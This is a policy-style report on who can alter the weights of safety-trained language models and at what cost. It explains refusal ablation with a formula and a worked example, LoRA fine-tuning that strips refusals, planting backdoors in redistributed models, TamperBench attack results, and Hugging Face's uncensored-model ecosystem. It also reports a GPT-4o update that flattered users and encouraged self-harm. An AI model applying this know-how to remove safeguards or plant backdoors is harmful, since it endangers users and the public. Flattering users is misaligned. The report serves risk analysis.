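# Which real adversaries can tamper with the weights of aligned AI models

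## Weights, safeguards and how to describe an attacker

A large language model answers a request by performing a long series of calculations on text. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the outcome, and a developer sets them by training the model on examples. Most developers also train their models to follow certain rules, such as refusing to help someone build a weapon. In this report, an aligned model is one that has had this kind of training. The term describes what the developer intended, so an aligned model can still misbehave.

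The effects of this training are stored in the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can weaken or remove the refusals. Some people can do this because a developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Others pay a provider to customise a model, break into a developer's computers, work for the developer, or run a closed model on their own premises under contract. Someone who has altered a model may also pass it on to people who think it is the original. Comparing these people requires fixed terms.

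### How training puts refusals into the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with input from over 100 experts, describes a neural network as layers of simple processing nodes with connections between them. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the finished weights are stored as a file of numbers. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, put the largest such files at terabytes and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model costs far less, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who obtains the file can therefore use the model without paying to train it.

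Training has two main stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a base model, has broad knowledge but no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Post-training then shapes its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the responses they want, which can include refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also describes adversarial training, in which developers devise attacks that draw out harmful answers and then train the model to refuse them. These post-training methods are together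 called alignment training.

Such training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge. A model that has learned to refuse questions about nerve agents still has most of the chemistry it picked up in pre-training, so an attacker who removes the refusal gains something useful. Developers can also try to keep dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that an attacker has less to gain by removing refusals.

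### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt x with a wanted answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the weights to raise the sum

log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The formula is indifferent to the content of the answer. Examples that pair dangerous requests with refusals make refusals more likely, and examples that pair them with compliance make refusals less likely.

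Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. Hu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 as their large test case. In that model, a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together hold about 98,000.

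On GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix, the file for a customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The small file is useless without the original weights, but anyone who has both can add the product BA to the original weights W₀ to get a complete model that is the same size as the original and runs as fast. LoRA reduces the hardware an attacker needs to alter a model, and the attacker can distribute the alteration either as a small add-on or as a whole model.

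### Safeguards outside the weights

Most people use AI models only as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A system can also include external safeguards, such as filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, checks on who holds an account, and monitors that look for misuse. Developers add these to alignment training so that a filter may still block a request that the model wrongly accepts. Bengio and colleagues call this layering defence in depth.

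How well a filter works depends on who runs the model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a closed model as one that people reach only through the developer's interface. The developer can see who is using it for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone may download and run. A developer can publish filters alongside the file, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. A filter is a separate program, and whoever runs the model can leave it off. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) adds that guard models, which are AI models that screen inputs and outputs, remain useful at deployment but cannot prevent changes to the weights.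 On a machine that the attacker controls, the only safeguards left are those inside the weights, which the attacker can edit.

### Tampering and prompting

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity so that its safeguards weaken or its behaviour changes. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to models that are open, that have leaked or that customers can fine-tune. Internal activity means the numbers a model computes between input and output. An attacker can alter these while the model runs, or edit the weights to make the alteration permanent. One such edit, refusal ablation, removes the direction in the model's internal activity that represents refusal, and requires no further training.

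*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) counts tampering as successful only if it weakens a model's safeguards and leaves its general abilities largely intact, because a model that complies with every request but can't write a coherent paragraph is of little use to anyone. It also distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals.

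In a black-box prompting attack, the attacker controls only the inputs to a model that someone else runs, and looks for wording that produces a forbidden answer. The weights do not change. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so developers cannot test every prompt, and the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. A prompt that works must also get past the external safeguards, and the developer may soon patch the weakness. An attacker who has successfully tampered with the weights can often get a forbidden answer with a plainly worded request.

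Prompting is also the baseline for judging the other routes. Someone who could have got the same answer through a chat window gains little by stealing a model. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, made a similar comparison when it assessed open weights, counting only risks beyond those of closed models, other technologies and weights already in circulation. Here, added risk means the harm a route makes possible beyond what the same attacker could do by prompting or other available means.

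### Reading, writing and asking

"Access to the weights" can mean permission to read the original file, to change a copy of it, or to change the original itself. Anyone who can read the file can copy it, and nobody can then stop them from altering the copy. Someone who can change the original, which the developer or distributor uses, can also change the model's behaviour for everyone downstream.

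A customer of a fine-tuning service can neither read the model's weights nor change them directly. The customer sends in examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uses the resulting model without holding its weights. The provider can inspect the examples, refuse the job, keep its filters running around the customised model and delete the model later.

Inside a company, the ability to copy a model's weights can be separate from the ability to change them. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so a developer can place them behind interfaces that resist copying. An engineer might then be able to start a training run that alters the weights but be unable to take a copy. A thief who reads a backup gets a full copy but has no influence over the model that customers use. Insiders may be able to both copy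 and alter the weights, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that their legitimate access lowers the barriers to stealing weights and to planting hidden triggers.

An attacker can also shape weights by planting text on public web pages in the hope that developers will train on it, but this falls outside these permissions. The attacker never touches an aligned model and cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filtering. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this a "spray and pray" operation.

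### Private copies and served copies

A private copy is one that only the attacker runs. Altering it frees the attacker from the model's limits without changing anyone else's model. A served copy is one that other people use, and altering it harms or misleads them.

Suppose an attacker downloads an open-weight model, trains away its refusals and asks it to help write ransomware. The developer may have published a hash of the original file, a short string computed from its contents that changes if any weight changes. The hash doesn't stop this attacker, who already knows that the file has changed. The developer might stop the attacker by making the model resist such changes, by keeping the relevant material out of its training, or by not releasing the weights.

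Now suppose he trains the model to leave a security hole whenever it writes code that handles payments. This is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. He uploads the model under the original developer's name, and an accounting firm downloads it to write software. Here the hash does help, because the firm can compare its file's hash with the published value, and a mismatch exposes the substitution. Testing the model's refusals would not reveal the backdoor, because he left them intact.

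Banerjee and Aarne recommend hashes and signed checkpoints (saved versions of a model) against attackers who swap the real weights for poisoned ones. The hash check fails if an insider alters the model before the developer computes the hash, because the hash will then match the altered file.

An attacker who tampers with his own private copy of a model can test and retrain it for as long as he likes. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) write in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender of released weights acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every update afterwards. An attacker who tampers with a copy served to other people may not be able to see how it behaves in use. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes an attacker who gets write access as a malicious maintainer, through a compromised publishing account, or by intercepting a download. Afterwards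 he sees neither the victim's queries nor the model's answers, so he has to choose the trigger for the hidden behaviour in advance.

Standard security vocabulary covers only part of this. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish confidentiality, which a thief breaches by taking weights, from integrity, which an attacker breaches by secretly altering a model that others rely on. The man with the ransomware breaches neither, because the weights were public and the original is unchanged. The catalogue of attacks on generative AI from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also has no obvious place for tampering with one's own copy. It lists misuse separately from integrity, but its index has only prompt injection under misuse and puts model poisoning, where the adversary controls the model's parameters, under supply-chain attacks.

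### The fields of an adversary model

An adversary model is a stated set of assumptions about an attacker. NIST's scheme covers the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne include the consequences of getting caught. RAND combines funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure into one scale of five categories, each including the capacities of those below it. A single scale suits RAND's subject, the theft of closed weights, but works less well for comparing routes to tampering, because more skilled attackers do not always have more access. For example, a hobbyist can change any of the weights in an open release, while a well-funded intelligence service may have no write access to a closed model.

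Six fields keep these things apart:

- **Access:** how the attacker comes to read the weights, write to them, or have a provider change them.
- **Skill:** anything from running someone else's script to penetrating a defended network.
- **Money and hardware:** the cost of getting in, altering the model and then running it, including the time each takes.
- **Aim:** what the attacker wants, and whether the target is a private or a served copy.
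- **Chance of detection:** both while gaining access and during later use. A thief may trip an alarm on the way in and then run the stolen model unobserved.
- **Reversal:** whether the developer can undo the change.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases that show when a developer can reverse a release, though neither involved an attack. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

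The table describes the typical case for each of the five routes and for the passing-on of altered copies. Individual attackers will vary.

| Route | Access | Skill | Money and hardware | Aim | Chance of detection | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Downloads the weights; can read and write | Low with ready-made tools | Low for small models, rising with size | Private copy without limits | Very low | No |
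| Fine-tuning service | Opens a customer account; the provider changes the weights | Low to moderate | Service fees; no hardware | Customised model for the attacker's own use, on the provider's machines | Moderate to high; the provider sees the data and the use | Yes, by deleting the model |
| Theft or leak | Breaks in, or picks up a leaked file; can then write to the copy | High for a break-in, low for a leaked file | High for a break-in; large models need costly hardware | Private copy of a closed model | Real during a break-in, low afterwards | No, once a copy is out |
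| Insider | Uses permissions that come with the job; may read, write or both | Moderate to high, with inside knowledge | Low; the employer's hardware may serve | Private copy, or sabotage of a served copy | Depends on logging and review | A served copy, yes, if someone notices; a copy taken outside, no |
| On-premise copy | Holds a closed model on local machines; reading and writing depend on their protections | Low to high, depending on those protections | Hardware already in place | Private copy, or a served copy for the holder's own users | Low if the machines do not report back | Only partly, through the contract and technical controls |
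| Passing on an altered copy | Starts from writable weights, then publishes them or replaces a trusted file | Moderate; others must also adopt the copy | Low if the starting point is an open release | Served copy that misleads or harms its users | Moderate; outsiders can inspect a public file | Only partly; a host can remove the file, but downloads remain |

An attacker can also move from one row to another. If an insider leaks a closed model onto a file-sharing network, anyone who downloads it is in much the same position as a user of an open release, apart from the legal risk.

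## What an attacker can do with writable weights, and at what cost

An attacker with a writable copy of an aligned model can train all of its weights further, train a small LoRA add-on, or calculate an edit to the weights without any training. Any of these methods can remove refusals. They differ in the memory, data and skill they require, and the cheapest costs less than a dollar on a small model.

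### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning uses the same procedure as the developer's post-training, but with the attacker's examples in place of the developer's. At each step, the training software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the answers the attacker wants, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that raises that probability. The attacker doesn't need to know which weights produce refusals, because training adjusts them automatically.

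The main obstacle to full fine-tuning is memory. For each weight, standard training software also stores the latest adjustment and running averages of earlier ones, bringing the total to about 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 bytes for the weight alone in the common 16-bit format. A model with 8 billion weights therefore takes up 16 gigabytes on disk but needs about 128 gigabytes of memory for full fine-tuning, more than the 80 gigabytes on an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip.

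LoRA avoids most of this because it trains only the small correction BA in W′ = W + BA. For example, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters. One of the model's matrices takes in 18,432 numbers and puts out 7,168, so it has 7,168 × 18,432, or about 132 million, weights. With a rank of 16, B has 7,168 × 16 entries and A has 16 × 18,432, for a total of 409,600. For this matrix, the attacker trains 0.3% as many numbers and needs the extra memory only for those.

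BA can change the matrix's output along only 16 directions out of 7,168. This limit probably matters little, because research on how models represent refusal suggests that it is fairly simple rather than a complicated skill spread across the whole model.

### Removing the refusal direction

As a model processes text, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. Their values at any layer are the model's activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that whether a model refuses depends largely on one direction in this space.

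Finding the direction takes a subtraction. The attacker runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations for each set at a chosen layer, and takes the difference between the two averages. Scaled to a length of one, this difference is the refusal direction r̂. The following projection then removes it from an activation x:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The number r̂ᵀx measures how far x points along r̂. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, x = (2, 1), and the refusal direction were r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then r̂ᵀx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along r̂, and the part of x at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so removing one direction leaves nearly all of it unchanged.

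An attacker can apply this projection at every layer while the model runs, or build it into the weights. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Arditi and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent. After the edit, no layer can write anything along r̂, so the model can no longer represent refusal in that direction. The edit is also a rank-one LoRA correction, with B = −r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW, except that the attacker calculates the values instead of training them. The attacker needs prompts but no example answers, and so does not have to find or write harmful material.

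The method also applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes editing the matrices of every expert in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the same direction. According to *WRDO* (2026), the edited model costs no more to run than the original, and public toolkits now carry out the whole procedure. An attacker can therefore run a program without understanding the mathematics.

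Refusal ablation has limits. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) cites work which found that refusal can span several dimensions, and that removing several directions can work better than removing one. The projection can also damage the model, because it sets the component along r̂ to zero, which may not be a normal value for that model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after the edit.

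### Why a few examples are enough

The training objective in the previous section adds up the log-probability of each token in the wanted answer. If the model already knows the subject, then once an answer has begun, it gives fairly high probabilities to the tokens that continue it sensibly, so training has little to correct there. Training mainly corrects the model's choice between starting to answer and starting to refuse. That choice is similar across thousands of requests, so what the model learns from a few dozen examples carries over to the rest.

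In tests by Hossain and colleagues, extra data made LoRA attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, only modestly more effective. Training on 64 harmful examples raised the model's score on a 0-to-1 scale of harmfulness to about 0.63. With 3,000 examples, nearly fifty times as many, the best attacks reached about 0.7.

Other evidence supports this. Young cites research showing that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and that the refusal direction is the same across languages. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on harmful examples in French worked nearly as well as fine-tuning them in English. The attack would not transfer this way if it had to teach each harmful answer separately.

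### Refusals, capabilities and backdoors

Adding a capability is harder than removing a refusal, because the training data must contain whatever the model lacks. If a developer kept certain virology papers out of pre-training, ablating the refusal direction would produce a model that answers virology questions poorly instead of refusing them. The attacker would also need the papers, or equivalent material, and enough expertise to tell whether the model had learned it correctly.

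*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) studies an attacker of this kind, who fine-tunes all of a model's weights to recover hazardous biological knowledge that the developer removed. The attacks run for 500 training steps, covering about 4,000 passages of text, with tests every 100 steps. Performance did not change smoothly, and some models temporarily recovered before getting worse again, so an attacker has to keep testing to know when to stop. However, eight of the eleven models were ordinary releases with no special defence, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much data an attacker needs to restore knowledge that a developer has deliberately removed.

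A model that lacks a capability often lacks only part of it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed cyber-security data from the later stages of training before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. To regain those 9.5 percentage points, an attacker would need suitable training exercises and a way to check the answers. The released model can still score 81%, and the only possible obstacle to using that remaining ability is that the model might refuse.

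To train a backdoor into a model, an attacker needs examples that pair a trigger with the hidden behaviour and examples of the model behaving normally without the trigger. This data can be simple, and the attacker can make it himself. It is harder to choose a trigger that appears when he wants it and seldom otherwise, and to make sure the hidden behaviour survives whatever other people do with the model. An attacker who wants only a compliant private copy doesn't need a backdoor.

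### How TamperBench measures tampering

TamperBench is the broadest test so far of how easily attackers can remove refusals. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The set included base models, post-trained models, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

TamperBench used nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, to imitate accidental tampering. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples, and three of those use jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular framing or phrase. The ninth, the embedding attack, alters the model's internal representation of the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. TamperBench did not test refusal ablation.

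Fine-tuning can fail if the attacker trains for too long or makes adjustments that are too large. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, using a program that chose new settings based on earlier results. They did not do this for the embedding attack, because each run required seven or eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run. The published fine-tuning scores thus describe an attacker who can make dozens of attempts and keeps the best one.

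Hossain and colleagues used two measures to choose the best attempt. StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests with an automated grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1. Refusals score 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. MMLU-Pro tests general ability with multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, each with ten options. They used 560 of these questions and discarded any attempt that cut the model's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value.

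This limit changes the results considerably. Qwen3-8B originally answered 59% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. When the search selected only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning reduced this to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but had lost most of the knowledge that would make its compliance dangerous. Under the 10% limit, its accuracy could not fall below about 53%.

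Neither measure is perfect. StrongREJECT's grader is a language model that judges whether an answer is convincing, not whether its instructions would work. Scores also depend on the grader. Across the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with the main grader and 0.76 with a second one. When an attack lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell by as much, but scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research, did not follow the same pattern. A model that stays within the limit may therefore have lost some or none of the skill that a would-be bioweapons maker wants.

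### What the attacks achieved

At least one attack on each of the 21 models, including the five hardened versions, produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while staying within the limit on lost ability. The table gives the mean score for each of the six attacks that trained on harmful examples.

| Attack | What the attacker trains the model to do | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | Comply when the request comes with a reason that competes with refusing | 0.84 |
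| Full fine-tuning | Comply with plainly worded harmful requests, changing every weight | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | The same, changing only a small add-on | 0.81 |
| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | Comply when a fixed phrase is present | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Comply with harmful requests in French | 0.76 |
| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | Comply when the request has a particular style | 0.76 |

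Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, but its lead over ordinary LoRA was only 0.03, so an attacker loses little by choosing LoRA, which is simple and cheap. Researchers originally designed jailbreak-tuning to get a small amount of harmful data past a provider's checks. TamperBench used only harmful data, because an attacker who holds the weights doesn't have to pass those checks.

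The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training on harmless text also weakened refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two attacks that used harmless text, compared with the 0.85 it reached after malicious ones.

A high score after tampering does not always mean that the tampering had much effect. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 under the most effective attack, but it had scored 0.64 before any tampering. A model can also score lower than another without having resisted tampering better. After the malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 and the base version of Qwen3-8B averaged 0.84, although the two refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

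Alignment training did not reliably make models harder to alter. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were somewhat less harmful than their base versions, but post-trained Llama models were slightly more harmful, apparently because post-training had made them better at following instructions of any kind.

Hossain and colleagues found that two larger models were no more resistant. They ran 30 trials on each, using LoRA with 64 harmful examples, against 1,350 in the main experiments. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Under competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.89. Two models are a small sample, and both are far smaller than the largest open releases, but there is no sign in these results that size protects a model. A larger model also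 has more knowledge for an attacker to use once its refusals are gone.

### The cost for a small model

The cost of tampering depends mainly on how much text the attacker trains on. The longest runs in TamperBench processed at most about 34 million tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so for a model with 8 billion parameters the total is

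6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.4 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 in ordinary use performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and would finish a run in a little over an hour. With LoRA, a model of this size fits on one H100. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One run therefore costs about $3 to $4, and a search of 40 runs costs $120 to $160 plus the cost of testing each result. These are upper estimates, because most runs in the search were much shorter.

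Refusal ablation takes even less compute. The attacker only has to run the model on some prompts and do one calculation for each matrix. This takes minutes on an H100, mostly to load the file.

Running the altered model needs less powerful hardware. An Nvidia L40S, a cheaper chip, can hold an 8-billion-parameter model. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists one rental company's October price for it as $0.97 an hour, or about $700 a month for continuous use. Someone with a good gaming computer could run a compressed version at home and pay only for electricity.

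### The cost for a very large model

Anyone can download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many as the small model above. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is the same size and uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts, according to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website. The amount of arithmetic depends on the 104 billion active parameters, but the attacker's hardware has to hold all 2.8 trillion.

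Memory is therefore the main cost. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured Kimi K3's files at 1.56 terabytes, even though they store most weights in about four bits each. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would take about 45 terabytes of memory, or at least 318 Nvidia H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each. Mills lists an H200 at $3.62 an hour, so these would cost about $1,150 an hour, not counting anything else that has to fit in memory.

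With LoRA, the original weights can stay compressed, and a cluster of 64 H200s has plenty of memory. The same 34 million tokens require about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than 15 hours of work for one chip at the speed assumed for the small model, but chips in a cluster would run slower because they wait for data from one another and some experts get more work than others. If each chip ran at a twentieth of that speed, a run would take the cluster about four and a half hours and cost about $1,050. Forty runs would cost about $42,000, though an attacker who used 64 examples, as Hossain and colleagues did with their larger models, would need far less computing for each run.

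Running the modified model costs more over time. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes running Kimi K3 on 16 H200s, with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each. At Mills's price, this costs $58 an hour, or about $42,000 a month. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for efficient use. Nvidia's newer B300 chips cost more, at $10.85 an hour each in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Sixty-four of them would cost about $694 an hour, or half a million dollars a month.

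| | Model with 8 billion parameters | Model with 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation | Under $1 | About $100, for an hour or two on 16 H200s |
| One LoRA run | $3 to $4 | About $1,000 |
| Search of 40 LoRA runs | $120 to $160 | About $42,000 |
| Running the result for a day | About $23 | $1,400 to $17,000 |
| Running the result for a month | About $700 | $42,000 to $500,000 |

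These figures are accurate to within a factor of several at best. They leave out the attacker's time and failed attempts, and the figures for the larger model assume that methods tested on models of up to 70 billion parameters also work on one with 2.8 trillion. Even so, for both models, a single LoRA run costs less than running the resulting model for a day. A very large model is expensive because of its size, and an honest user pays the same to run it.

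Attackers can rent hardware by the hour, so the monthly figures matter only to someone who wants continuous use. A person with a short list of questions could rent 16 H200s for ten hours for about $580. A criminal group that wanted to offer the model to customers around the clock would need a budget closer to a small company's.

Skill also limits who can use the largest models. The user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200s tried two common programs for serving models, and one failed with a memory fault on that hardware. Anyone altering such a model must first get it running across several machines, which takes experience that a hobbyist with an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't need.

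## Open releases: who alters downloaded models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit its weights to remove its refusals for the modest sums calculated above. Few people need to, because volunteers have already published thousands of altered models on Hugging Face.

### From download to altered copy

An altered model usually reaches users in four steps. A developer publishes the weights. Someone with the right skills removes the model's refusals and uploads the result as a new model. Someone else compresses that version, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer, and uploads it again. A user then installs the compressed copy or uses an application that another person built on it. The developer takes part only in the first step and may never learn about the others.

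The Combating Terrorism Center cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as a closed model whose developer could withdraw access over a government's security concerns. A developer that releases a model openly gives up that power, along with account checks, monitoring and patching. It can publish a corrected version, but the old one keeps working, and an attacker will choose whichever is easier to misuse. Hugging Face can delete a file from its site but not the copies people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to tell who is accountable for a harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the risk of misuse from openly releasing models with dangerous capabilities persistent and irreversible.

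### One upload serves many users

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) traced this chain on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. At least 1,055 accounts made originals and at least 1,011 made copies. Only 24% of the makers did both.

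A few accounts produce many of the altered models. Twenty-two makers produced 31% of the originals, while 61% of makers published just one. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, and the busiest of them, which takes requests from the public, produced 36%. Other people published about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals under their own names. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) covers 8,608 altered models and attributes nearly 86% of their downloads to 20 providers.

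Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of how the model represents them. Then the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that does the job with a single command. According to 10a Labs, production of original models with refusals removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of makers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

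Ease of installation may have done more than ease of alteration to spread the use of altered models. On GitHub, a site for sharing software, the number of new applications that rely on altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before Heretic appeared, and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in only 14%. The timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the rise, but it suggests that most application builders use whatever is easiest to install. Another 110 of the projects refer to Telegram, a messaging service where the end user only has to message a bot.

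For an open release, the skill to assume in the adversary model is often that of the best uploader whose altered model is available, even if the person asking it questions has no skill at altering models. That person's own ability still limits what he can do with the answers.

Copying also makes takedowns less effective. An account that had published 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of its models still circulate. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that a third of the unrestricted models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other hosting platforms.

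### How many altered models there are

Counts of altered models differ by thousands because they cover different things. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report by the US broadcaster NPR, gives a figure that covers only models altered by abliteration, the popular name for refusal ablation.

| Source | Count | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
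| Lin and colleagues, August 2025 | 11,598 | Models without refusals, including compressed copies and base models | Software inferred each model's status from the models and data it came from; the researchers tested a random 84 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories (a repository is one model's page and files) with altered safety behaviour | Search for safety-related keywords |
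| 10a Labs, to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Models altered to remove refusals, and compressed versions | Keyword searches and known makers' pages; a language model sorted 17,727 results |
| WYSU, May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 | Abliterated models | Hugging Face's own listing |

The largest count, by Lin and colleagues, requires the most caution because about three-quarters of its models are compressed copies and some had no refusals to remove. Its most downloaded model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads but is an ordinary base model that its developer released without safeguards. The 10a Labs figures also have an unknown error rate, because nobody compared the language model's sorting with human judgements.

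All of these numbers are small compared with Hugging Face as a whole. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on February 28, 2026, so the entire 10a Labs collection makes up less than 0.5% of them. But every count leaves out people who alter a model and keep it to themselves, share it privately, or share it through other sites such as China's ModelScope.

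Most of the uploaded models work as labelled. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Lin and colleagues found that compliance rose from 12.5% to 68.0% in abliterated models and from 20.6% to 77.6% in models altered by training. Compression changed the rate little. In a July 2026 pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, which the Combating Terrorism Center published, two altered models from public repositories complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

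Download figures are a poor guide to how many people use these models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that repeated automated downloads of the same file inflate the totals, especially for small models. A service that downloads a file once and runs it for thousands of customers counts as only one download.

### Makers, sellers and criminals

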